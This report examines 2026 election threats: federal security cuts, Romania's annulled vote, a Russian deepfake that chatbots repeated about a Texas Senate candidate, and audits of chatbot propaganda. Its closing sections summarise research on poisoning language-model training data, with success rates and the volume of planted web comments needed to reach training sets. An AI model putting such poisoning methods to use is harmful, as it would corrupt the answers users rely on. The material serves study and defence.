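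CISA also wrote that attackers had tried to get into the registration databases of all 50 states and had succeeded in at least 20 over the past decade. That figure is easy to misread, because attackers who get into a database may not have changed any records, and changing registration records isn't the same as changing votes.

Neither account of the plan lists false claims about voting among the threats. AP adds that the document mentions no specific 2026 threats from Russia, Iran or China, which have all tried to meddle in US elections through hacking or influence campaigns. Landers and Adams of PBS News report that CISA's leaders had acknowledged on an August call with state officials that foreign actors were trying to influence the elections, but gave no details.

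The plan does have a goal about belief, "to ensure the American people can trust voting systems". CISA seems to expect this trust to follow from better security. Some of its advice could help, since paper ballots and observers at the count give skeptical voters something to check.

Federal agencies did address deception in three notices in mid-October, each time as part of another problem. On 16 October the FBI and CISA issued a joint alert, which the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, lists as *Cyber Threat Actors Use a Variety of Techniques to Target Election and Campaign Officials*. EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026) says the alert is mainly about phishing, in which attackers use AI to write messages that seem to come from an election office or a campaign and trick people into giving up passwords. An official who falls for such a message has a false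 belief about who sent it, but the agencies are concerned with what the attacker can then steal or disrupt.

The day before, the FBI had published two notices of its own. *Scammers Exploit 2026 U.S. Midterm Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026) describes how scammers use AI-made voices and images of candidates to steal money and personal data. In one scheme, scammers text people that they aren't registered to vote and send them to a fake registration page. The text could also make registered voters think they can't vote, but the notice covers only theft and fraud.

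The other notice comes closest to protecting belief for its own sake. The FBI (2026) listed intentionally lying about the time, place or manner of an election to stop people from voting as a federal crime, and asked the public to report it. This would cover a deliberate fake notice about a polling place, but not a chatbot's unintentional error or a false story that somebody rigged the count. The FBI also suggested that people report misleading posts through the social media companies' own tools, so voters would be making the kind of report that CISA once passed on for election officials.

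According to Mchunu (2026), in *Election Officials Flagged as High-Value Targets in New Federal Cyber Alert*, the FBI investigates foreign influence and interference while CISA helps keep election systems resilient. Mchunu's post is a personal blogger's paraphrase of the joint alert, and the FBI's job of investigating influence operations is different from telling voters what is true.

The day before the vote, the New York Times reported that in 2024 CISA ran a war room with state and local officials, updated reporters every few hours and tried to educate the public about foreign disinformation. The newspaper expected the agency to be "largely absent" in 2026. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes the passage.

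### Both goals lost support

The administration cut work on false claims, but election offices also lost technical services. If it had cut only the work on false claims, the two jobs would have been cleanly separated, with CISA protecting systems and no one specifically responsible for countering false claims.

| Service | Before the cuts | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration tests and exercises | Free from CISA | CISA offered them in September, but several states said they had been unavailable |
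| Warnings and tools from the EI-ISAC | Free to election offices | Paid membership, at less than 20 percent of its former level by June |
| Regional election advisers | At least one in each of 10 regions | Forced out in 2025; CISA began reassigning other staff as liaisons in summer 2026 |
| Election-day situation room | Run by CISA | Planned by the EI-ISAC, with nobody from DHS |

The membership figure comes from an NPR report, *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections this year* (Parks, 2026). It probably understates how many offices still had some access, because some states pay for all their counties and the EI-ISAC has struggled to let those counties know. Sneed and colleagues found uneven membership across 44 states in July.

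Two secretaries of state told AP about services they had lost. Steve Simon of Minnesota expected to pay private companies about $250,000 for penetration tests, and Shenna Bellows of Maine wanted intelligence briefings about foreign adversaries to resume. The loss of the briefings may be more serious, because a state can hire someone to test its network but, as Simon pointed out to AP in 2025, it can't buy classified intelligence. Briefings also serve both goals, since officials can learn from them about a planned hack or hoax.

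CISA's help varied from place to place. Los Angeles County said in late 2025 that it still got threat intelligence, network monitoring and equipment testing from CISA, although it now had to pay for some services. West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, Kris Warner, said CISA still checked his state's public websites for security problems. Sneed and colleagues report that officials in a few states got occasional help, sometimes by not mentioning that a security assessment was for elections. Paul Pate, Iowa's Republican secretary of state, told them his office had learned from CISA how to run exercises and could now teach others. Bellows and Simon are Democrats, so party probably explains some of the difference in tone, but not all of it. Paul Lux, a Republican election supervisor in Florida, told NPR he had heard of no county in his state that had recently received CISA's services.

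Congress tried to reverse the cuts in April 2026 by giving CISA $39.61 million to continue the election programme as it had been in 2024, including the advisers and the EI-ISAC. By 2 September none of that money had reached the EI-ISAC, according to a letter from Senator Padilla's office (2026). The president's budget proposal for 2027 would abolish the election programme. It would also cut penetration testing for all critical infrastructure by about 60 percent, or roughly 240 tests, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

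Money is one obstacle, and distrust is another. Matt Crane, a former Republican county clerk who runs the association of local election officials in Colorado, told NPR that he was discouraging counties from working with DHS because he didn't trust it to keep their data confidential. The secretary of homeland security, Markwayne Mullin, had voted in Congress against certifying the 2020 result, and in summer 2026 he threatened to prosecute election officials who didn't cooperate with the administration. On the August call, one official asked why the states should trust CISA when its boss wanted to jail them. CISA's free tests can't protect counties that won't let its staff near their networks.

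### The case for the cuts

The administration mainly argues that CISA had turned to censorship and neglected its real work. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, wrote to Congress in 2025 that CISA had been "more focused on censorship than on protecting the Nation's critical systems". He called its offices a hub for violating the First Amendment. Republicans similarly argued that the Foreign Malign Influence Center's efforts against foreign disinformation suppressed conservatives' speech. DHS presented the September 2026 plan as the result of CISA's change of course. In the announcement, *DHS Releases 2026 Election Infrastructure Security Plan "Securing the Next 250"* (2026), Mullin said that CISA had "returned to its core mission to protect critical infrastructure".

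Critics reply that the censorship charge is false and the work was too small to have distracted anyone. Wales put its cost at under $2 million, which is less than a tenth of one percent of the budget. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, adds that the work began during Trump's first term at the request of Republicans in Congress.

The small budget is a good answer to the claim that CISA neglected its systems work, but a weaker answer to the complaint about speech. A government agency needs almost no money to forward a post to a social media company, and very few staff to put pressure on one. Someone could reasonably want CISA to stop forwarding posts but still publish accurate information about how votes are counted.

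The "core mission" argument doesn't account for most of the cuts. If CISA should protect systems and leave beliefs alone, that was a reason to close the misinformation work, but not to cut the penetration tests, the advisers and the EI-ISAC. The administration argues in part that states and local governments should take on more of this work themselves. It also kept some technical work, and Nextgov/FCW's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) notes that the 2027 proposal preserves money for threat hunting, the search for intruders already inside a network. Those may be defensible choices about who should pay for security, but they are separate from the objection to censorship, and they left election offices with less of the protection that the administration said it wanted CISA to focus on.

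### Romania's annulled vote

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom few polls had shown as a contender, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election with about 23 percent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis released summaries of intelligence about the election, and two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the vote. Romanians abroad had already started voting in the run-off, which was due on 8 December.

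The summaries described both kinds of attack. Romania's domestic intelligence service, the SRI, counted more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems. Attackers had compromised a server with electoral map data, and stolen logins for election websites had appeared on Russian cybercrime forums. The SRI thought, based on the scale, that the attacker had a state's resources. But a count of attacks is weak evidence of damage, since automated tools can make thousands of attempts in a day. The documents didn't show that anyone had altered the result. Romanians vote on paper, and the court had confirmed the first round on 2 December after ordering a recount.

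The online campaign was mostly on TikTok. According to the documents, a network of about 25,000 accounts that promoted Georgescu became very active two weeks before the vote, and nearly 800 of them had existed since 2016 with almost no activity. One supporter had paid about $381,000 to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu.

The court annulled the election because of how the campaign had influenced voters, not because of the cyberattacks. Its ruling cited the manipulation of voters through the opaque use of digital technologies and AI, in breach of electoral law, and money from undeclared sources. The court held that these had distorted the vote and given one candidate an unfair advantage. It had accepted the count four days before the annulment.

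The evidence for that was strongest on money, because somebody had evidently paid for promotion and Georgescu had declared no spending. It was much weaker on Russia's role. The foreign intelligence service described how Russia usually behaves, but published little that tied this campaign to Moscow. Later that month the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced one of the TikTok campaigns that helped Georgescu back to payments by the National Liberal Party, a mainstream party with its own candidate. Nobody established how many voters the videos had persuaded, so Georgescu might have reached the run-off without them.

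The court had also acted on its own initiative, within two days, on summaries whose underlying evidence the public couldn't examine. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, advised that courts should not annul elections based solely on classified intelligence. It also warned that the effect of an online campaign on voters is hard to prove. Undeclared spending is easier to prove, because payments leave records and the law already defines what a candidate must report.

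## How can an AI system mislead people when nothing has been hacked?

Unlike Romania's election, the 2026 Senate race in Texas involved no known cyberattack, yet Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated a false accusation against a candidate.

### A fake accuser in Texas

The day after early voting began, an account on X posted a video of a man who said that a candidate had sexually assaulted him at a middle school years earlier. The candidate had taught there at the time, so the story fitted his public biography.

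The account used the name of a real former pupil. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reports that the fact-checkers phoned him the next day. He told them the man in the video wasn't him and that Talarico had never abused him. He guessed somebody had taken pictures from his Facebook account. An AI detector rated the two clips in the post 99.1 and 99.8 percent likely to be AI-generated, but the former pupil's denial is much better evidence because detectors make mistakes.

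*Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), a partisan newsletter, describes how the video spread. Somebody opened an account in September and waited a month before posting the video. Fifteen bots shared it at once, and then a right-wing account with 185,000 followers shared it too. The video had more than 850,000 views within a day, before X suspended the original account.

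The next morning NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results, though the pages it cited didn't mention the matter. Jessica Brandt, who used to run the Foreign Malign Influence Center, describes this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

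| Step | What happened | Did anyone break an access control? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Somebody opened an X account under a real man's name | No. Anyone can open an account, though impersonation can get it suspended |
| Publication | The account posted the video | No |
| Spread | Bots and a popular account shared it | No |
| Retrieval | The AI tools picked up the claim | No sign of it. These tools are built to read public pages |
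| Summary | The tools wrote answers that repeated the claim | No sign of it |
| Reader | Anyone who asked could get a false answer | No |

The photos may be an exception. If somebody had to get into another person's Facebook account to copy them, that was a breach, but nobody has reported one.

Retrieval is the hardest step to reconstruct. Brandt describes a simple mechanism in which Russian operatives put the story online and several language models absorbed and repeated it. That is probably right in outline, but AI Overview's citations didn't lead back to the video or to anything about it, so an outsider can't tell which page supplied the claim.

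By 21 October somebody had accused Talarico, so answering NewsGuard's question with just "yes" would have been literally true but misleading. A good answer also needed to include a warning that the accuser was probably a fake.

### Who made the video?

Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, attributed the video with high confidence to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblowers. In 2024, the group had pushed a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reports that Darren Linvill, a media forensics expert at Clemson University, reached the same conclusion because the new clips resembled the group's earlier ones and accounts that shared them had also shared its older material.

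That is decent evidence, though an account that keeps sharing a group's videos may belong to the group or to someone who just likes them. Because two independent teams agree, it is more likely that the account belongs to the group. Separately, Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, examined the video and thought it was likely AI-made. He also looked at a fake newscast about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, that attributed invented claims to a former intern. Farid called the newscast a "fairly low-tech fake".

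The Russian embassy didn't immediately respond to questions, and it has denied interfering in past US elections. CISA didn't respond either. In earlier elections, before the federal cuts, the agency publicly identified some videos as Russian.

X took down the original posts and suspended the users, but a week after the video appeared copies were still online, some with hundreds of shares. Google and Microsoft didn't answer NewsGuard's requests for comment. In September, both had announced safeguards for the midterms, and Microsoft had warned that election information "changes quickly and can be incomplete, contested, or stripped of essential context", which describes the Talarico story well.

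### How an assistant turns web pages into an answer

A language model on its own answers from patterns it learned in training, which ended before the latest news. A search-based assistant adds several steps:

1. Software turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages.
3. The software copies passages from some of those pages into the model's input, next to the question.
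4. The model writes an answer based on the passages, usually with links.

Nothing in this chain checks the event itself. The model has only the passages and what it learned in training. It can compare passages that disagree and consider which publisher is more reliable, but when they all agree, it has much less basis for judging whether they are accurate.

Suppose an AI assistant reads the top ten search results. On a question that newspapers have covered heavily, a propagandist has to get his pages ranked above theirs. He faces no such competition for an accusation he has just invented, because no newspaper has covered it. Researchers call this gap a data void. On 21 October Lead Stories searched two news sites for the accusation against Talarico and found no report from an established outlet. A careful person would treat that lack of coverage as a warning, but an assistant that summarises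 whatever it finds can easily miss it.

Voids on famous subjects don't last long because reporters and fact-checkers soon fill them. The danger is greatest in the first hours, which is a problem when people are already voting in an election.

Obscure subjects can stay empty for years. Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports on an Oregon man who, according to the FBI, used AI Overviews to convince women that he was a professional football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of them. Hardly anyone else has a reason to write about an unknown man's football career. (If he planted the material for Google's software to find, this was also a deliberate attack on an AI system's sources, a kind of case that needs separate treatment.)

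Brandt wants AI companies to tell users when an answer rests on few or weak sources, as many search engines do. One advantage is that the companies wouldn't have to decide who is telling the truth. But a true accusation also often starts with one person and no press coverage, so it would get the same warning as a false one.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Some researchers suspect that its operators are writing for AI systems more than for people, and that the volume of articles shifts chatbots' answers towards Moscow's version of events. Others think chatbots use such sites mainly when they can't find anything better. If the first group is right, the network should affect answers even on well-covered topics, rather than only in data voids, where better sources are scarce, as the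 second group's explanation implies.

NewsGuard reported the highest failure rates. Its 2024 audit covered a different Russian operation, a set of fake local newspapers linked to John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow. Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024) reported that NewsGuard gave ten chatbots 57 prompts each. Of the 570 answers, 152 contained explicit disinformation and another 29 repeated the false claim with a disclaimer, according to figures reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In March 2025 NewsGuard ran a similar test with 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network and found that ten chatbots repeated them about a third of the time.

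Academic researchers tested four chatbots later that year and got a very different result. About 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked sites, often with a warning that the source was disputed. The researchers attributed most of these cases to missing sources.

Much of the gap probably comes from the questions each group asked. NewsGuard starts with claims it knows are false and already circulating. Its regular monitor, described in Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), uses neutral prompts, prompts that assume the claim is true, and prompts that imitate a person who wants help spreading it. The last kind is a reasonable test of whether a propagandist can use a chatbot to spread false claims, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users get false answers. Neither a third nor 5 percent is the rate at which chatbots mislead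 the public, because neither group sampled the public's questions.

Auditors also count different things. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a finding by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, that "state-aligned propaganda appeared in 57 percent of responses" to questions about global conflicts. The think tank objected that the tools frequently cite state-aligned media, and in July, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) raised a similar concern. But a chatbot can link to Russian state television to explain what Moscow claims, as newspapers do every day. A citation is a problem if the answer adopts the claim, or if the user can't tell what sort of outlet the claim came from.

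### The newest audits

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is the most useful recent test because it compared chatbots with ordinary search. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the testers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July, they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines.

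The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They left the stories unchallenged less often than the search engines did. A search engine counted as failing to challenge a story if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the plain links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories they covered, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of theirs.

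The grading was strict, and some answers marked as failures were mixed. Meta AI, for example, attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it; the story came from a video impersonating the magazine. The chatbot said it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. Google objected that many answers marked as failures gave useful context and that real users rarely ask such questions. Both objections have some merit, but they would be stronger if Google published how often users ask such questions.

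NPR's results fit the missing-sources explanation fairly well. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that his working paper found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce. He and others also found that fact-check articles may greatly improve a model's answers once those articles enter its training data.

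The evidence on Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, is harder to interpret. State-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. Decode39's *Claude’s propaganda blind spot* reports that a separate NewsGuard audit found Claude repeating false claims in 15 percent of tested cases and citing Russian state-affiliated sources more often than before. Those sources may have caused the errors. But a search also returns bad sources when there are no good ones, so a lack of good sources would produce the same pattern.

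The two explanations can both be true. A network that publishes enough articles on enough subjects will sometimes be the first to fill a gap in coverage, whether or not its operators had chatbots in mind. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. AI companies should block or downgrade the network's sites if the problem is volume, but if the problem is gaps in coverage, blocking one network leaves room for the next, and prompt fact-checks would do more good.

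NPR asked its questions only in English, which probably made the chatbots look more reliable. One question was about a petition against Taiwan's president, and ChatGPT's answer included a warning that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked about the petition in Mandarin, DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that over a third of Taiwan's population had signed, and Copilot cited a site from a network of 13 fake news outlets. Because these are different chatbots, the difference in their answers can't be attributed to language alone. However, NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, and the researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom.

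### Errors without an adversary

Chatbots also give wrong information about elections when nobody is trying to trick them. In July 2024, after President Biden left the race, X's chatbot Grok wrongly told users that the deadline for changing the names on the ballot had passed in several states. Five secretaries of state complained, and X changed Grok to send people with election questions to a government voting site. Earlier that year, the AI Democracy Projects asked election officials and other experts to rate five models' answers to questions that voters might ask. They judged about half of the answers inaccurate, including one that said Californians could vote by text message.

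Those models are long out of date, and the project tested them without the search tools that most chatbots now use. Web access should help a lot with polling places and deadlines, since counties and states publish them. But even an answer with links can make claims that its sources don't support. NPR reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found this was true of about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Most of those claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated.

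Election officials may not find out about errors like these, because each user sees the answer privately, whereas fact-checkers can find a false post on X.

The law may give companies more reason to care about false answers. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that a German court held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, a decision Google is contesting. This kind of liability would help a business or a candidate with a reputation to defend. A voter who missed a deadline because of a chatbot's error would probably find it harder to prove a loss, or to show what the chatbot had said.

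### Legal fakes in campaign advertising

Talarico was the subject of AI fakes long before October, and American groups released the earlier ones under their own names. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, released an online ad in which a fake Talarico seems to speak into the camera. Dale, in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*, noted that the ad lasts more than a minute and that the committee had not previously shown a fake candidate talking so realistically for so long. According to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), the fake Talarico calls radicalised white men the greatest domestic terrorist threat in the country.

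Over several days, another group, Citizens for Sanity, posted six AI-made ads mocking Talarico. PolitiFact describes one that shows him as a dishevelled street preacher wearing a sign that reads "God is nonbinary". Viewers are more likely to recognise that ad as satire than one that shows a man talking calmly in front of a Texas flag.

Texas bans using deepfakes to deceive voters, but according to Common Dreams, the law covers only state races and only the last 30 days before a vote, so it doesn't apply to a US Senate race. By the same reasoning, it wouldn't have covered the Russian video, even though that appeared 14 days before the election. Attempts to strengthen the law failed in the legislature.

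The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, has kept the main count of AI-made ads. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* reported 33 by May 2026, and its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported at least 164 by 4 September, with just under $80 million spent on them. The project's October figures were 220 ads and at least $137 million (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the total at $187 million, with 90 percent of the ads coming from Republican-affiliated groups.

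These totals are minimums. The project finds ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and its own monitoring, so it will miss a convincing, unlabeled ad that no reporter noticed. The totals also include any ad that campaigns made or enhanced with AI, without separating fake speeches from changes that deceive nobody about anything important, such as an artificial sunset behind a real candidate.

In May, 48 percent of the AI-generated political ads tracked by the Wesleyan project had a disclaimer. The share among AI ads in general is probably lower, because the project finds ads partly by searching for disclaimers. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a report that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos had no disclaimer. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026), who run the Wesleyan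 project, blame a patchwork of state laws.

A named sponsor helps because viewers who notice that Senate Republicans paid for an ad about a Democrat can discount it. They couldn't do that with a supposed victim whose account hid its origin. But viewers who mistake the footage for real still have a false belief about what Talarico said, so an ad can be legal and still undermine information integrity.

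### Fake celebrities and inflated views

In early September 2026, Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian accounts, warned of deepfake videos on X in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher appeared to urge people not to vote for Democrats. The clips carried the logos of real news outlets. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that Bot Blocker attributed them to Matryoshka, a Russian bot network separate from Storm-1516.

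In October two Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, told Politico about a classified intelligence report. They said it concluded that Moscow was using AI to spread disinformation and undermine trust in candidates and the elections. The public can't check the report, and both men belong to the party that the videos attacked, though they added that Russia might also target Republicans who support Ukraine. According to Meduza, the intelligence agencies had found no proven Russian attempts to hack election systems or campaign networks. On that evidence, Russia tried to influence beliefs in 2026 without attacking those systems, unlike in 2016.

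Much of the celebrity videos' apparent audience was fake. Meduza cites a Bloomberg investigation which found that such posts could gain up to 200,000 views in their first hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts. Real audiences don't behave like that. The operators may have inflated the counts to impress their employers or to make the clips look popular. Either way, a reporter who repeats the number exaggerates the operation's reach.

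The Talarico video probably reached more real people, since a popular account shared it. Meduza reports that one post got more than 1.3 million views. But some of those views may have come from bots or people scrolling past, and many of the people who saw it presumably didn't live in Texas.

Even less is known about the AI answers. Brandt argues that chatbots gave the story "the authority of an answer rather than a post" and helped it reach a much broader audience than a meme could. The first claim is plausible, but there are no figures for the second, because the only people known to have asked the question were NewsGuard's testers. Google and Microsoft could say how many others asked about Talarico on 20 and 21 October, and what answers their tools gave.

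Those numbers would measure exposure, not the effect on votes. Someone who read the false answer may not have believed it, may have seen the correction the next day, or may already have decided how to vote. After the 2024 election, NPR (2024) reported no indication that Russian, Iranian or Chinese efforts had swayed the results, and nobody has shown such an effect for the 2026 videos. Either could still have had an effect, because a shift of a few thousand votes can't be detected from the result of a statewide race. To learn whether a message changes minds, researchers have to run controlled experiments.

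## When does an attack on a system become an attack on belief?

Chatbots repeated the Talarico story without anyone having to break into a system. Other operations combine the two harms. Attackers leak stolen documents, claim a hack that didn't happen, plant false text in a model's training data, or slip instructions to someone's AI assistant.

### Stolen documents that are genuine

In 2024 Iranian hackers tried to steal and leak material from Donald Trump's campaign, as the GRU had done to the Democrats in 2016. The Justice Department's *Three IRGC Cyber Actors Indicted for 'Hack-and-Leak' Operation* sets out the charges against three employees of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Prosecutors allege that around May the men began breaking into the personal accounts of people connected to the campaign, and that they stole emails and internal papers. The law presumes the men innocent.

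Account security could have stopped the hackers early. CyberScoop, citing court documents, reports that on about 23 May they failed to log in to one person's email, which led the provider to issue a password recovery code. They then got into the account and used it to compromise a campaign official's personal account. According to the Justice Department, the group's methods included tricking people into giving up such codes. Requiring a physical security key to log in would probably have prevented this, but these were personal accounts, so the campaign's technicians may have had no say in how people protected them.

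Once the documents had been stolen, security staff could do little. In late June and early July the hackers emailed stolen material to three people they thought worked with President Biden's campaign, none of whom replied. They then offered journalists documents about Trump's possible running mates. Trump's campaign disclosed the breach on 10 August, according to ABC News' *Iranian operatives charged in the US with hacking Donald Trump's presidential campaign*, and major news organisations that had received the material chose not to publish it.

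So editors, not engineers, kept the documents from the public. This was harder than deciding to block a false story, because the documents were genuine and some voters would have wanted to read them. The prosecutors didn't have to weigh this. They say the men wanted to undermine a candidate, but charged them with offences such as fraud, identity theft and unauthorised access to computers, not with trying to sway voters.

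Some leaks seem meant to frighten more than to persuade. Handala, a hacking group linked to Iran, published what it said were private files of the Israeli party leader Gadi Eisenkot. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian hackers claim access to Eisenkot's private documents, photos* reports that the files included the home address of his son, who died fighting in Gaza.

### Claims of a hack that didn't happen

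An attacker who wants people to distrust a vote count doesn't have to alter it. In October 2020, Iranian operatives circulated a video that seemed to show somebody hacking into state voter websites and producing fraudulent overseas ballots. US prosecutors, who charged two men the next year, said the intrusions in the video were simulated. Behind the video was a real but much smaller breach, in which the operatives exploited a misconfigured state website and downloaded records on more than 100,000 voters.

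Configuring that site properly would have kept the voter records from the forgers and made their video less convincing, but they could still have made it. Many states sell or release parts of their voter rolls, so a forger can get real names without hacking anyone.

The claim is also hard to rebut, because the election office has to show that something didn't happen. An expert may be able to confirm this from the office's logs, but most voters would have to take the expert's word for it. A recount of paper ballots is better evidence, since it settles whether the totals are right even if the hack was real.

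Partly true claims are harder still. Days before Russia's parliamentary election in September 2026, a group calling itself CikLeak said it had broken into the systems of the country's election commission and its contractors. *Hackers claim breach of Russian election systems days before parliamentary vote* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that an independent Russian outlet authenticated the group's documents, but that it was unclear whether the hackers had reached any system used for voting or counting. Genuine documents show that someone gained access to some system, but people can easily read more into them. CikLeak said it wanted to expose how the authorities could manipulate results, not to disrupt the vote.

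A group's reputation for hacking can be useful even without another hack. *Iran-linked Handala hacking group sends bouquets and letters to Israel polling sites* (Combs, 2026) describes how Handala posted pictures of flowers and letters outside Israeli voting centres in October. Delivering flowers takes no hacking skill, but the group had previously compromised the FBI director's personal email accounts, which presumably made the flowers more menacing.

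People also make such claims when no attacker has prompted them, as they did after the scanner fault in Westchester. Equipment problems in Florida led to similar claims (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*). False claims about elections tend to follow the same pattern every cycle (Brouard and Harper, 2026, *Anticipating Election Misinformation in the 2026 Midterms*). Officials can therefore write much of their explanation before anything breaks.

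### How much planted text changes a model's answers

With data poisoning, months can pass between the attacker planting a falsehood and a user getting it as an ordinary answer.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested how far a planted falsehood spreads. They further trained eight models on text that included false capitals, such as Berlin for France, each of which appeared in 1,000 statements. The models had between 0.5 billion and 48 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They also trained copies of the same models on matching text with the true capitals.

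In direct comparisons of the two cities, a poisoned model gave a higher probability to the false one 96 to 100 percent of the time. With 500 statements per country, the two smallest models still gave a higher probability to the true capital in 15 of 33 cases.

The researchers then made the models use what they had learned. In a guessing game, a simple program picks a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, each about four of the cities. The false capital was picked much less often in this test. Poisoning raised its share of the picks by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model. But accuracy fell in all eight models, from 88 to 62 percent in Google's Gemma-2-9B, and many of the extra mistakes were cities other than the planted one.

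Asking a model the question directly is a poor way to measure the damage from poisoning, because it can overstate the damage or miss it. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, after 500 statements per country, the program switched from the true capital to the false one on 18 boards. On 12 of those boards, the model still preferred the true capital when asked directly.

Retraining on the truth restored the right answers but not always the ability to use them. In one set of runs, the corrected models favoured the true capital at least 96 percent of the time but scored only 11 percent in the game, slightly worse than guessing. Models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88 percent after the same correction. Tian and Rizoiu saw this in a single model, and only when the false statements had replaced the true ones. When they added the false statements alongside the true ones, the corrected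 model still scored 83 percent.

The researchers also tested the effect of real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over the fires, but had charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit ones. The researchers included 100 passages of the false posts in a short training run, making up 1.76 percent of the text. When the resulting models were asked for summaries and briefings about the fires, 15 of 36 answers included arson arrests as fact, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so a check for that number would have missed the other eight.

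An outsider would struggle to supply so large a share of a model's training text, and smaller amounts have less effect. In one test in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 40 false facts. The model believed 8 percent of them after one document per fact, 28 percent after 100 and 32 percent after 500. These rates suggest that repeating a false fact in more documents soon adds little, though they aren't comparable with Tian and Rizoiu's, which only show which of two named cities a model prefers.

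Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text in the main training run instead. They trained five models from scratch, the largest with 1.3 billion parameters, and tested preferences rather than facts by mixing in text that praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus.

| Planted share of the training text | Largest model prefers the praised company | After tuning as an assistant |
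|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

One part in 100,000 was enough to shift the raw model by 11 points. Most of that shift disappeared once the researchers tuned the model to behave like an assistant, and larger models generally kept less of it than smaller ones. That is mildly reassuring, although commercial models are far larger than any of these and may behave differently.

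Standard tests may not reveal such changes. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up 0.001 percent of the training data. Harmful answers to adversarial questions rose by 4.8 percent, but the model's scores on standard benchmarks didn't change.

Repeated checks during training could also miss a change. *Layer of Truth* (2025), which tested models with up to 7 billion parameters, found that a model's preferred answer often stayed the same for a long stretch and then flipped abruptly.

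Developers can intervene when they collect the data. Graf and colleagues imagined an attacker who has no access to a developer's systems and posts comments on other people's websites. They found comments on 3.4 percent of a sample of web pages. In simulations, 72 percent of planted comments survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5 percent of those passed the filters of one open dataset. An attacker who tried pages at random would therefore succeed on about 0.13 percent of them and have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data.

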